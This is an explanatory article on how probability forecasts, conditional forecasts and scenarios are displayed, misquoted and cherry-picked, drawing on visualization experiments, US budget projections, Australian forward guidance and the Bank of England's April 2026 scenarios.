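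Yang and colleagues also tried two ways of making people more forgiving of surprises. One widened the displayed distribution to offset people's tendency to treat a strong favourite as a certain winner. The other marked the actual result on the forecast distribution after the election, to show that it had been among the possible outcomes. Neither had much effect on average, and marking the result sometimes lowered trust ratings, perhaps because it reminded people of the miss.

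Widening the distribution would be a bad idea for an AI forecaster. Doubling the spread of the house-price forecast would raise the displayed chance of a fall from 35% to 42%, and the buyer could then quote a figure the system never forecast.

These experiments show which displays people kept choosing after a surprise, but not whether Davis's supporters and Roberts's supporters read the same probability from a display.

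### Several forecasts in one chart

When several forecasts disagree, the way a chart combines them can change what people decide. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) asked people to decide whether to send blankets to protect alpacas in Peru from the cold. Sending blankets for a night cost $1,000 from a budget, and failing to send them before a freezing night cost $5,000. With a single forecast, sending blankets was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

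Participants then made decisions using several forecasts at once. In the first experiment, 156 people saw either seven fairly evenly spaced curves, one for each forecast, or a "p-box", which shows only the outer edges of the set. With either display, they gave more weight to the worst-case forecast than to the best-case one.

In the second experiment, 142 people saw 20 curves, with 19 bunched near one edge and one standing apart. They tended to follow the bunch and discount the outlier, though they still leaned somewhat towards caution. Discounting the outlier is reasonable if the 19 forecasters worked independently, but not if they all relied on the same model. An AI company could rerun one system 19 times and make a competitor's forecast look like a fluke, without altering any of the results.

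A p-box avoids this problem because it doesn't show how many forecasts lie in each place. But for the three house-price forecasts, its edges would show a 28% and a 42% chance of a fall, the figures that an owner and a buyer would like to quote.

The caution that Sarma and colleagues observed could work against wishful thinking. Everyone in the alpaca task had the same worst case, but owners fear a fall in house prices and buyers fear a rise. If each gave more weight to their own worst case, the owner would lean towards 42% and the buyer towards 28%, the opposite of what each wants. People who must act on a forecast may therefore read it differently from people who only want to use it to win an argument.

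If a website put the summary first and the individual forecasts behind a link, many readers wouldn't open the link, as with the linked table of probability words. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, 2025) compared three ways of showing ten forecasts of Covid-19 cases: separately, as a summary based on their medians, or both. Each participant saw one of these displays and had to advise friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school.

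People who saw only the ten forecasts responded differently from those who saw only the summary, apparently because of outliers. People who eventually saw both responded similarly whichever they saw first. This is a good reason to print the forecasts and the summary together.

The same paper reviews research that found similar problems with hurricane forecasts. People who saw a wider "cone of uncertainty", the shaded area that shows where a storm's centre may go, expected more damage, apparently because they mistook uncertainty for storm strength. People who saw individual tracks expected less damage and perceived less uncertainty. Other studies found that people treat the tracks as the limits of what could happen.

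Someone can also pick a few tracks out of the set. On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. Within about half an hour, the National Weather Service office in Birmingham replied that the storm would not affect Alabama. Three days later, Trump defended the warning by posting a spaghetti plot from the South Florida Water Management District. He wrote that almost all the models had shown the storm hitting Georgia and Alabama as well as Florida.

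Some of the lines reached Alabama, but many did not, and the map was a week old. Newer forecasts correctly showed the storm turning north along the Atlantic coast. The lines were genuine model output, but the map gave no probabilities for them, so readers couldn't tell from it how likely a track through Alabama had been. The map carried a printed note that official advisories superseded it, but this didn't stop people from using the map this way.

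On the same day, Trump showed reporters an official map on which someone had extended the forecast cone into Alabama with a black marker. People spotted that change almost immediately. Choosing a few tracks from an old map is harder to expose, because a critic has to know what the other tracks and the later forecasts showed.

### Putting the missing context back

Adding the missing context automatically can make such choices easier to see. *Visualization Guardrails* (Lisnic, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites that let people make charts from public data. Earlier research had found that more than 40% of the charts Covid sceptics shared on Twitter made their argument partly by cherry-picking countries, other items or periods. For example, one tweet showed cases rising steeply in Gibraltar after nearly everyone there had been vaccinated, with no other country for comparison.

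Lisnic and colleagues call their additions guardrails and tested four of them:

- faint lines inside the chart for comparable countries or stocks
- the average inside the chart, with a shaded band for the middle half of the data
- a miniature chart beside the name of each country or stock
- a strip beside the chart showing every value in the data

In the first experiment, 130 people tried to make misleading charts. They played public health officials promoting a weak policy against a virus, or financial advisers promoting poor investments. Each person chose what to plot and wrote a caption for four charts, two with a guardrail and two without. The researchers removed charts with irrelevant selections or unusable captions, which left 427 of the 520.

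The miniature charts made cherry-picking easier. People needed 21 clicks on average instead of 32, and 106 seconds instead of 143, because they could see at a glance which lines would suit their argument. Context inside the chart tended to make cherry-picking harder. People reported more mental effort when the chart showed the average and its band. The faint lines were the guardrail that people most often said made the task "much more difficult", though opinions were divided.

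Two people refused to finish a task, and one of them wrote, "I can't. I'd be a liar." Others found a different argument. For example, when the added context showed that a policy had done badly, one participant wrote that its peak "comes fast but comes back down just as fast". A guardrail like this can expose one misleading comparison, but the caption writer can still look for another.

In the second experiment, 160 other people judged these charts. Those in the virus scenarios saw a chart that played down the danger, then decided how much of $100 to spend on health insurance before visiting an affected area. In one scenario, they spent an average of $45 when the chart had no guardrail and $63 when it had the faint lines. They spent $56 with the miniature charts, a smaller but statistically significant increase, and $55 with the average and its band, which was not significantly different from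 having no guardrail.

No guardrail had a significant effect in the other virus scenario or in the two investment scenarios. Afterwards, 38% of participants said they hadn't noticed the guardrails, and another 23% had noticed them but hadn't understood them.

The third experiment removed the captions and controlled the data more tightly. Each of 675 people saw one chart and rated whether it supported the claim that a particular stock had the highest returns of the year. The chart showed all five stocks, left out the best one, or left out the best two, so the claim was false in the last two cases.

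The faint lines made people much more sceptical of both false claims and had no effect on the true one. The average and its band worked only when the chart left out the best two stocks and the stock in the claim was below average. The miniature charts had a weaker, borderline effect in the same case, and the strip of values had little effect.

People's explanations suggest why the average often failed. Among those who saw the average with the most misleading chart, 13 of the 15 who rejected the claim pointed out that the stock was below average. Of the 31 who accepted the claim, nine mentioned the average but didn't use it correctly. Lisnic and colleagues therefore recommend drawing context in the same style as the rest of the chart, because readers who understand one line can understand a second.

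A designer still has to decide which lines to add. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (May 2026), Nadib, Kogan and colleagues compared five methods for choosing them, using answers from 487 people. Every chart showed a stock or country that had done slightly worse than average, with a caption calling it one of the best investments or most effective responses to Covid. Each participant saw one chart with no added context and two with different kinds of added context.

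Participants estimated where the country or stock ranked in the full data, from 0 to 100. The added context reduced their average error by 5.3 points for Covid and 3.25 points for stocks. The useful methods showed how the whole dataset was distributed, for example by plotting the stocks closest to the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

Adding similar countries or stocks to a chart didn't reliably make people more accurate, and for Covid it made them less accurate than showing no context. The similar countries may all have done unusually badly, which would make a mediocre result look good. Someone who wanted to mislead could therefore cherry-pick the context too, and defend the choice as a fair comparison.

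The added context also raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although the captions were false. Lines chosen at random raised trust about as much as carefully chosen ones. Nadib and colleagues call random lines a possible "false friend" because they add credibility without adding meaningful context. People may have been right to find a chart with more context more trustworthy, even though its caption was false. Still, a guardrail could make a misleading post more convincing to readers who see a thorough-looking chart but don't check the caption against it.

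Context drawn inside a chart should survive a screenshot better than context beside it. A single straight crop can remove a miniature chart or a strip of values outside the main plot and leave a chart that looks complete. Faint lines inside the plot cross the same area as the line someone wants to share, so cropping them out would cut into that line too. A person could paint over them or redraw the chart, but that would falsify the image, as with the marker on the hurricane map. Lisnic and colleagues make this argument for their design but didn't test what happens when people crop the charts.

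They also suggest protecting context that has to sit beside a chart, for example by building it into an axis or drawing a frame around everything, so that cropping it out visibly damages the chart. Context that is easy to remove still has some value, because other people can reply with the full chart.

All of these guardrails were designed for charts of past data. For a forecast, the missing context is usually the rest of the distribution, which the system already has. A fan chart of changes in house prices could label the region below zero "35% of outcomes" and the region above it "65% of outcomes", with each label placed so that a crop of the region includes it. The question and the forecast date could run faintly across the middle of the plot, which would make it harder to pass off an old forecast as current. Nobody has tested these additions on people who want the forecast to come out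 a particular way. A test could copy the first guardrail experiment and ask people to make the most misleading crop they can.

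## Conditional forecasts and the loss of the condition

House prices depend partly on things nobody knows yet, such as whether the central bank will cut interest rates. A forecaster can show this with a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. This shows readers what would change the forecast, but it also gives them more numbers to quote, and each number is correct only when quoted with its condition.

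### Two branches and an overall figure

The probability of an outcome given a condition, written P(outcome | condition), is the chance that both happen divided by the chance that the condition holds. For house prices:

P(fall | cut) = P(fall and cut) ÷ P(cut)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the central bank cuts rates this year, and a 15% chance that it cuts them and prices fall anyway. The chance of a fall given a cut is then 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. Suppose also that the chance is 50% if the bank doesn't cut.

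Every fall in prices happens either with a cut or without one, so the overall chance is the sum of those two cases. This is the law of total probability:

P(fall) = P(cut) × P(fall | cut) + P(no cut) × P(fall | no cut)

= 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% = 35%

In 100 such cases, the bank would cut rates in 60, and prices would fall in 15 of those. It would not cut rates in the other 40, and prices would fall in 20 of those, for a total of 35 falls. The overall chance of a fall must lie between 25%, the chance if the bank cuts rates, and 50%, the chance if it doesn't. Where it lies in that range depends on how likely a cut is. If the chance of a cut were 80%, the overall chance of a fall would be 30%. If the chance of a cut were 20%, the overall chance of a fall would be 45%.

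AI systems don't always obey the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven leading language models short sets of records, such as a log of machine faults. In separate conversations, the models estimated the overall probability of an outcome, the probability of each possible condition, and the probability of the outcome under each condition. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent. Their direct estimates of the overall probability differed from those implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least consistent, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

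If a system's direct answer was 35% but its branches implied 40%, the owner could quote one figure and the buyer could calculate the other. Software can prevent this by always calculating the overall figure from the branches. That makes the forecast consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since Potash found that the direct answer was usually less accurate than the calculated one for some models and more accurate for others. For all of these models, larger gaps between the two figures went with larger errors, so a developer could treat a large gap as a warning before anyone knows the outcome.

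The branches may also be less reliable than the overall forecast. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 language models on a computer strategy game. They replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from the same point, so they knew the true probabilities. The models made forecasts, learned one fact about what happened next, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, they nearly always changed their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecasts were no better than the first. The models ran on low reasoning settings and the game was unfamiliar, so specialised systems may do better on real events. Still, if an AI says a rate cut makes a fall 25 points less likely, a reader should probably trust the direction of the change more than its size.

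### Dropping the condition

If people drop the condition, the owner can say there is a 25% chance of a fall and the buyer can say there is a 50% chance. Both misquote the system, which gave an overall chance of 35%. But both numbers appear in the original forecast, so a quick check might not catch the mistake.

A more careful buyer could write that if the bank doesn't cut rates, prices are as likely to fall as not. This is accurate and states the condition, but it leaves out that a cut is more likely than not. Readers need to know both the condition and how likely it is.

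Budget projections can lose their conditions when people summarise them. In February, the Congressional Budget Office (2026), which analyses the budget for the US Congress, projected that federal debt would reach 120% of GDP in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stayed the same. In testimony about its methods, the office explained that such projections are "not intended to be a prediction of budgetary outcomes". The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published the same day as the new projections, stated that debt "will reach a record 120%" of GDP by 2036. It credited the figure to the budget office, but anyone who copied that sentence would pass on an unconditional prediction.

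The projection also assumed the trade policy of November 2025, and that assumption soon failed. On 20 February, the Supreme Court ruled that President Trump's extensive use of tariffs was illegal (Bove, 2026). The budget office then estimated that ending those tariffs would add $2 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2036 (Fortune, 2026). By late April, Trump had moved to replace some of the tariffs, and the office's director gave a lower, provisional estimate of $1.1 trillion (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Anyone still quoting the February projection as a prediction was relying on a condition that no longer held.

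The choice of condition also affects the forecast. According to a Brookings budget update, outcomes would be even worse under "current-policy" projections, which make more realistic assumptions than the law allows the budget office to make. The office's baseline assumes that laws will stay the same, but the office gives no probability of that, so the baseline covers only one scenario and there is no overall forecast.

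Central banks often forecast inflation on the assumption that interest rates will follow a particular path, such as the one financial markets expect. Someone who quotes only the inflation figure leaves out that assumption. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* explains that conditions can also get lost when a central bank describes the likely path of interest rates. During the pandemic, the bank said it would not raise its main rate until inflation was sustainably between 2% and 3%. In February 2021, it added that it did not expect to meet this condition "until 2024 at the earliest". Many people heard a promise to keep rates unchanged until 2024 and thought the bank had broken it when it raised rates in May 2022.

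The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that people found a date easier to understand and remember than a set of economic conditions. But the bank had also contributed to the misunderstanding. Its separate policy of holding down the yield on government bonds that matured in April 2024 made the date look firm. It also said nothing publicly about what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected, so people heard about only one scenario. It had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" the message.

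Borrowers in the Australian case had an obvious reason to hear a promise, but the date was also easier to repeat, so the case doesn't show that people dropped the condition because they wanted low rates. Conditions may disappear in retelling as signs of reliability did in the experiments by Graeber and colleagues, though those experiments didn't test conditions.

### Swapping the condition and the outcome

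The chance of a fall given a rate cut is 25%, but the chance that there was a cut given a fall is 15 out of 35, or 43%. Someone who mistakes the second figure for the first makes a fall after a cut sound much more likely than it is.

The difference can be larger in a forecast's written rationale, which often cites past cases. A buyer who reads there that unemployment was rising before eight of the last ten falls in house prices might conclude that rising unemployment means an 80% chance of a fall. But if unemployment rose 40 times over the same period, only eight of those rises, or 20%, came before a fall. A system can prevent this mistake by reporting how often the outcome followed the condition, as in "prices fell after 8 of 40 rises in unemployment".

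People make a similar mistake with simple logical rules. In one task, they are told that any card with a T also has a 7, and that a certain card has a 7. Around 75% conclude that the card has a T, according to *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, even though the rule allows cards with a 7 and no T. The rule has no exceptions, so the figure doesn't show how often people would swap the condition and the outcome in a probability forecast.

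Some people also read a conditional probability as the chance that both things happen, which in the house-price example is 15%. In one experiment described in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, about 15% of participants made this mistake with statements about randomly chosen objects, while more than 60% gave the correct conditional probability. According to the same paper, people don't make this mistake with everyday statements about topics such as global warming, so they may not often misread forecasts this way.

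### Mistaking a prediction for an effect

A conditional forecast can be accurate and complete and still mislead people about cause and effect. Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for home buyers, and governments usually introduce such subsidies when the housing market is already weak. Out of 100 similar cases, the market is weak in 50 and strong in 50:

| | Cases with a subsidy | Prices fall | Cases without a subsidy | Prices fall |
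|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak market | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Strong market | 10 | 1 (10%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All cases | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

In this example, the subsidy lowers the chance of a price fall by 10 points in both kinds of market. Yet prices fall in 42% of the cases with a subsidy and only 28% of those without, because most subsidies come when prices are already likely to fall. An opponent of the subsidy could quote both figures, with their conditions, to suggest that it makes falls more likely.

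To find the effect of the subsidy, a forecaster has to ask what would happen if the government introduced it regardless of the market. Statisticians write this as P(fall | do(subsidy)). If the state of the market is the only thing that affects both the subsidy and prices, and the subsidy doesn't change whether the market was weak to begin with, the answer comes from giving each kind of market its usual weight:

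P(fall | do(subsidy)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

P(fall | do(no subsidy)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The same problem applies to interest rates. The 25-point difference between the two branches of the house-price forecast doesn't mean that a rate cut would lower the chance of a fall in prices by 25 points. Central banks often cut rates when the economy is weak, so the true effect could be larger. It could also be smaller if banks tend to cut rates when inflation is falling and lower inflation itself helps buyers.

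Forecasting sites publish pairs of conditional questions that invite this mistake. When Metaculus introduced them, its examples included the chance of a war between the United States and China if China's GDP overtook that of the US. It said the pairs were a step towards helping people understand "the impact of particular events and policy decisions". Ought, a research organisation that ran an earlier series on the site, acknowledged that the causes were hard to work out but said the comparisons gave information about impact. The comparisons can give such information, but a difference between the two forecasts in a pair may also come from something that affects both the condition and the outcome.

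Scoring doesn't correct the mistake. Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition comes true, so forecasters can score well by predicting that outcome accurately, even if they misjudge the condition's effect. They also have little reason to work hard on unlikely conditions. An error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score on an ordinary question, but only 0.002 on a branch with a 5% chance of being scored.

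People readily infer causes even when nobody has claimed one. In one experiment in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023), Americans read statements such as "Denoden is associated with an increased risk of Flembers", where both names are nonsense words. Asked which was more likely to cause the other, participants chose the first in 87% of answers. In a later experiment, participants could answer that a third factor explained both, but most still thought the first caused the second. They had no wishes or prior beliefs about Flembers, so people can make this mistake without motivated reasoning. Readers who prefer a particular policy may make it even more easily.

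An explicit warning helps only if people pass it on. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases. For some releases, they suggested adding a statement about whether the research could show cause and effect. Such statements appeared in 15% of news stories when the researchers had suggested them and 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. When a press release contained a statement, 20% of the resulting stories had one too. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that most retellings leave the warning out. The researchers found no sign that the statements reduced news coverage of the research.

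A system can instead answer the causal question directly. Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast infections in a simulated epidemic if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in the main comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. The models had a description of the disease and the vaccine's effect, a 95% cut in the risk of infection per exposure, so the task was much easier than estimating the effect of a housing subsidy.

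### How wishes affect the reading of two branches

Experiments on motivated numeracy come closest to testing motivated reading, because their tables compare results with and without a policy. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 Americans a version of the problem about either gun control or skin cream. A common mistake is to look only at the results with the policy. Overall, participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

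People were 75% more accurate when the same figures appeared on two number lines of equal length, one above the other, which let them compare the proportions by eye. The lines helped about equally whether or not the result suited people's politics, so, like the dual format, they may not have brought the two sides closer together.

The evidence on bias is mixed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports that a representative sample of Americans read such tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after adjustment for prior beliefs. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

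These tables all described past results, and participants only had to say which conclusion the evidence supported. They did not read a forecast, judge how likely its condition was, or repeat it to anyone. There is little evidence on motivated reading of conditional forecasts, and it is unclear whether an owner who hopes for a rate cut would remember the 25% better than the 50%.

### Three layouts

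A forecaster could print one branch, both branches, or both branches with the condition's probability and the overall figure.

| Layout | What the system prints | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One branch | There is a 25% chance that prices fall if the central bank cuts interest rates. | 15 words |
| Both branches | There is a 25% chance that prices fall if the central bank cuts interest rates, and a 50% chance if it does not. | 23 words |
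| Both branches with the overall figure | There is a 35% chance that prices fall. The chance is 25% if the central bank cuts interest rates, which is 60% likely, and 50% if it does not. | 29 words |

If the forecast includes only one branch, the owner has a favorable line to quote, but the buyer has none unless they ask for the other branch. Readers also have to guess what happens if the bank doesn't cut rates. In the research on logical rules, about 55% of people who learned that the condition was false concluded that the outcome was false too. Similarly, someone who reads that prices will probably hold up if the bank cuts rates may assume that they will probably fall if it doesn't, when the chance of a fall is only 50%.

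Printing both branches removes the guesswork but lets each side accurately quote the one it prefers. The two branches are also consistent with any overall probability from 25% to 50%, so an owner can get a low figure by deciding that a cut is certain. That may be wishful thinking, or the owner may have information about the central bank that the system lacks.

The fullest layout still contains both of those quotations, but its first sentence is correct on its own, so people who stop reading early still get the best single answer. Readers can also compare the 60% with their own view. An owner who thinks a cut is 90% likely can calculate a 27.5% chance of a fall, but has to defend the 90% to anyone who disagrees. If the bank cuts rates and nothing else has changed, readers can replace the 35% with 25% without waiting for a new forecast.

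Word order could make the condition harder to drop. Someone quoting "a 25% chance that prices fall if the bank cuts rates" can lose the condition by stopping early. They would have to remove the middle of "a 25% chance, if the bank cuts rates, that prices fall" to do the same. The second version is clumsier, and its advantage is only a guess. "A rate cut would reduce the chance to 25%" is smoother and keeps the condition, but it turns the prediction into a claim about cause and effect.

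The fullest layout is only six words longer than the version with both branches, but it takes more effort to read because readers have to keep four percentages apart, three about house prices and one about the central bank. It also doesn't stop people from treating the difference between the branches as the effect of a cut. A sentence could warn against this, but the press-release trial suggests that few people would repeat the warning. If the reader is deciding whether to take the action that the forecast is conditional on, the system should estimate the effect of that action and label the estimate as an effect.

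A chart could make the comparison somewhat easier, but separate charts are easier to share separately. US storm forecasters faced a similar choice. On 19 April 2023, they wrote that storms might not form in central Oklahoma but could be severe if they did. Their map showed only a 5% chance of tornadoes, with no marking for strong ones. More than a dozen tornadoes struck that evening. Bunting's *Upcoming Changes to Storm Prediction Center (SPC) Day 1, 2, and 3* (2026) announced new forecasts, starting around March 2026, of how severe storms would be if they occurred. *Investigating How NWS Meteorologists, Emergency Managers, and the Public Interpret Conditional Intensity* (Ernst, Fellman and colleagues, 2025) had found in earlier tests that people preferred simple, separate maps to one map with several layers, and that the severity information made them more concerned. If someone shares only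 the severity map, viewers may not realise that storms are unlikely to form.

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of branches in a forecast. Three conditions produce eight branches, each with its own probability, and few people would read them all. Extra detail can also create misunderstandings, as the Reserve Bank of Australia found when it explained that inflation would probably depend on wages growing by more than 3% and many commentators thought it had set a target for wages. An AI system should therefore usually print only the condition that changes the forecast most. Forecasters who want to cover several conditions often combine them into a single story, called a scenario.

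## Scenarios with and without probabilities

A scenario describes how events could unfold under stated assumptions. One scenario for house prices might be that energy prices stay high, the central bank doesn't cut interest rates, some owners can't afford their new mortgages, and forced sales push house prices down. Unlike a 35% probability on its own, this explains how a fall could happen. But forecasters often publish scenarios without saying how likely they are, so an owner can dismiss this one as far-fetched and a buyer can treat it as the forecast.

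### What scenarios are for

Planners use scenarios to find out how a decision would turn out under different conditions. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) gives the example of the Colorado River, where the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states to find ways of managing its water that would make the region less vulnerable. In this kind of planning, analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in nearly all of them, even if it isn't the best plan for any single forecast.

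Planners can do much of their work using scenarios without probabilities. If a home buyer could keep paying the mortgage after a 10% fall in prices and a rise in interest rates, they don't need to know how likely that combination is. Probabilities matter once protection has a cost. A buyer who rents for another year to avoid a possible fall in prices pays a year's rent for that protection, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the fall is.

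### The dispute over probabilities

Climate scientists have argued for more than 25 years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios based on storylines about how the world's economy and technology might develop. Six computer models turned the storylines into numbers. Some researchers pressed the team that wrote the scenarios to give each one a probability, or at least to say which was most likely, but the team refused.

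They argued that probabilities would be misleading because nobody knew enough about the technology and politics of the coming century. They also pointed out that people react to forecasts and so change what happens. For instance, buyers who trust a forecast of falling house prices could decide to wait, and so help cause the fall.

A second worry is that people will ignore any scenario with a low probability. Juanchich and colleagues found some support for this when the low probability was described as "unlikely", but much less when it was described as "a small possibility", so people may ignore these scenarios partly because of the wording.

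The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that policymakers need probabilities and will make up their own if scientists don't provide them. A reader given three scenarios without probabilities may be tempted to assume that all three are equally likely, or that the middle one is the forecast and the others are its limits. People make similar guesses about the values inside a range given without probabilities.

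Schneider's argument seems stronger for most AI forecasts, because developers can check the forecasts' calibration fairly soon. When a scenario's probability is uncertain, a system can give a range, such as 20% to 40%, which is still much more informative than giving no number.

"Scenario B has a 60% chance" only makes sense if the forecaster says which outcomes count as Scenario B. If Scenario B is a published path for inflation, the chance that inflation follows it to the nearest tenth of a point in every quarter is practically zero.

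### Why details make a story convincing

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely but can make it seem more likely. This is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982 about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were typically more than three times as high.

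This can't be right, because every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations break down:

P(invasion and suspension) = P(suspension) × P(invasion | suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

The same rule applies to house prices. The chance that prices fall is 35%, and the chance that they fall without a central bank rate cut is 20%. If forced sales cause a quarter of the falls without a rate cut, the story in which rates aren't cut and forced sales push prices down has a 5% chance. Readers may still find that story more believable than a fall of any kind, because it gives them a cause to picture.

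Some psychologists think such experiments exaggerate the error. In the best-known version, people judge whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. They may take the first option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That misreading can't explain the conference result, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. But the Polish story may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group had overlooked, which would make their higher estimate reasonable.

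A scenario can improve a reader's judgment by pointing out a neglected risk, but it may also lead the reader to think the whole story is more likely than its ending alone. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer reported in 1999 that people make this mistake less often when asked how many cases out of 100 fit each description. A system could therefore write that prices fall in 35 of 100 such cases, and that forced sales cause the fall in about 5 of those 35.

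### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England has tried several ways of combining scenarios with forecasts. After criticism of its slow response to high inflation, it commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke advised the Bank to drop fan charts, put less emphasis on its central forecast and make more use of scenarios. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*, he thought scenarios would help the public understand the reasons for the Bank's choices and the risks to its forecast.

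In *BOE's New Scenarios Risk Clouding Rate Message*, Robinson describes how the first attempts went badly. In September 2024, the Bank of England outlined three ways in which inflation might develop. Soon afterwards, two newspapers interviewed its governor, Andrew Bailey, and neither clearly mentioned the three cases. One quoted him as saying that the Bank could be "a bit more aggressive" in cutting interest rates if inflation kept falling. The other stressed that cuts would be gradual. The pound fell after the first interview, until the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, said in a speech the next day that he thought the case for gradual cuts was the most likely. Bailey's remark about faster cuts was conditional, but Robinson notes that such nuances can get lost when journalists want soundbites.

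The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for April 2026 contained three scenarios and no central projection. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and nobody knew how long they would stay high. The scenarios differed mainly in the path of energy prices and in the strength of "second-round effects", which happen when higher energy costs lead workers to seek higher pay and firms to raise other prices.

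| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak oil price, per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price at the end of the scenario | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong |
| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | Over 6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

For all these figures, the Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, peaking at 4.2% in 2027. It gave no probabilities for the scenarios.

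The nine officials who set interest rates each explained their own view in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary and minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee meeting* (2026).

| Official | View of the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Andrew Bailey | Most weight on B, with slightly weaker second-round effects, and some weight on C |
| Sarah Breeden | Most weight on B; C not likely |
| Swati Dhingra | All three still possible |
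| Megan Greene | Second-round effects at least as strong as in B; inflation may end up between B and C |
| Clare Lombardelli | More weight on B than on A; C plausible but not the central case |
| Catherine Mann | Stronger second-round effects than the scenarios assumed |
| Dave Ramsden | Equal weight on A and B; C not completely ruled out |
| Alan Taylor | More weight on outcomes close to A; B "not-implausible" and C more extreme |
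| Huw Pill | In every scenario, second-round effects more likely to be stronger than assumed than weaker |

Publishing scenarios without probabilities let officials with different opinions work from the same document. But it also gave readers nine opinions to choose from, all expressed in words. Readers who wanted higher interest rates could quote Greene or Pill, and those who wanted lower rates could quote Taylor.

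Even Bailey's fairly clear statement leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If a reader takes "some weight on Scenario C" to mean 10% and puts the other 90% on B, the weighted average of the two scenarios' inflation figures for the second quarter of 2027 is 3.4%. With 40% on C, it is 4.2%. According to Morningstar's *Outlook for BoE rates uncertain after "active" hold*, Bailey said at the press conference that volatility made it harder to predict how likely Scenario C was. That difficulty is a good reason to give a wide range of probabilities, but readers still can't tell whether 10% or 40% is closer to what he meant.

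### What newspapers and traders took from them

Several news stories led with the most alarming number. *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* (Kelso, 2026) began with inflation of 6.2% and interest rates of 5.25% in a "worst-case scenario", and said in the second paragraph that these were "not a forecast". *Rising household costs ‘will be felt hardest by those already struggling’* (The Independent, 2026) also called 6.2% a worst case, and said inflation could rise to "as much as" that figure. *Bank of England warns inflation could rise to 6.2%* (Hewson, 2026), an article from an investment platform, gave the number in its headline without mentioning a scenario.

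None of these reports invented the 6.2%, but their emphasis is misleading in two ways. Scenario C was not the worst possible outcome, because its first-year energy prices were in the upper part of the range that traders thought possible and could have gone higher. Kelso's opening sentence also combined two numbers from different calculations. The Bank's figure of over 6% inflation assumed that interest rates would peak at 4.2%, so the 5.25% peak must have come from elsewhere, probably the Bank's separate estimates of how it might respond.

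Not every outlet chose the highest number. Reuters (2026) described all three scenarios in order but added its own labels, such as "least inflationary" for Scenario A. These few articles don't show how the press as a whole covered the scenarios.

Traders thought rate rises were slightly less likely after the announcement, even though some headlines that day reported that rates could rise to 5.25%. Market prices had implied about three rises by the end of the year, and afterwards they implied 2.6, according to Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026). The implied chance of a rise in June dropped from 70% to around 60%.

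The scenarios may not have caused the market's reaction, because traders learned at the same time how the officials had voted and what they had said about growth. At least one analyst, Brown (2026), found the scenarios useless as a guide to interest rates, calling them "too disparate to provide any signal at all" in *April 2026 BoE Review*.

The Bank of England brought back a central projection three months later. Its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented the projection alongside a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario, and said that together they did not "reflect the full distribution of risks". Bank officials judged that inflation was more likely to be above the central projection than below it, but again didn't say how much more likely.

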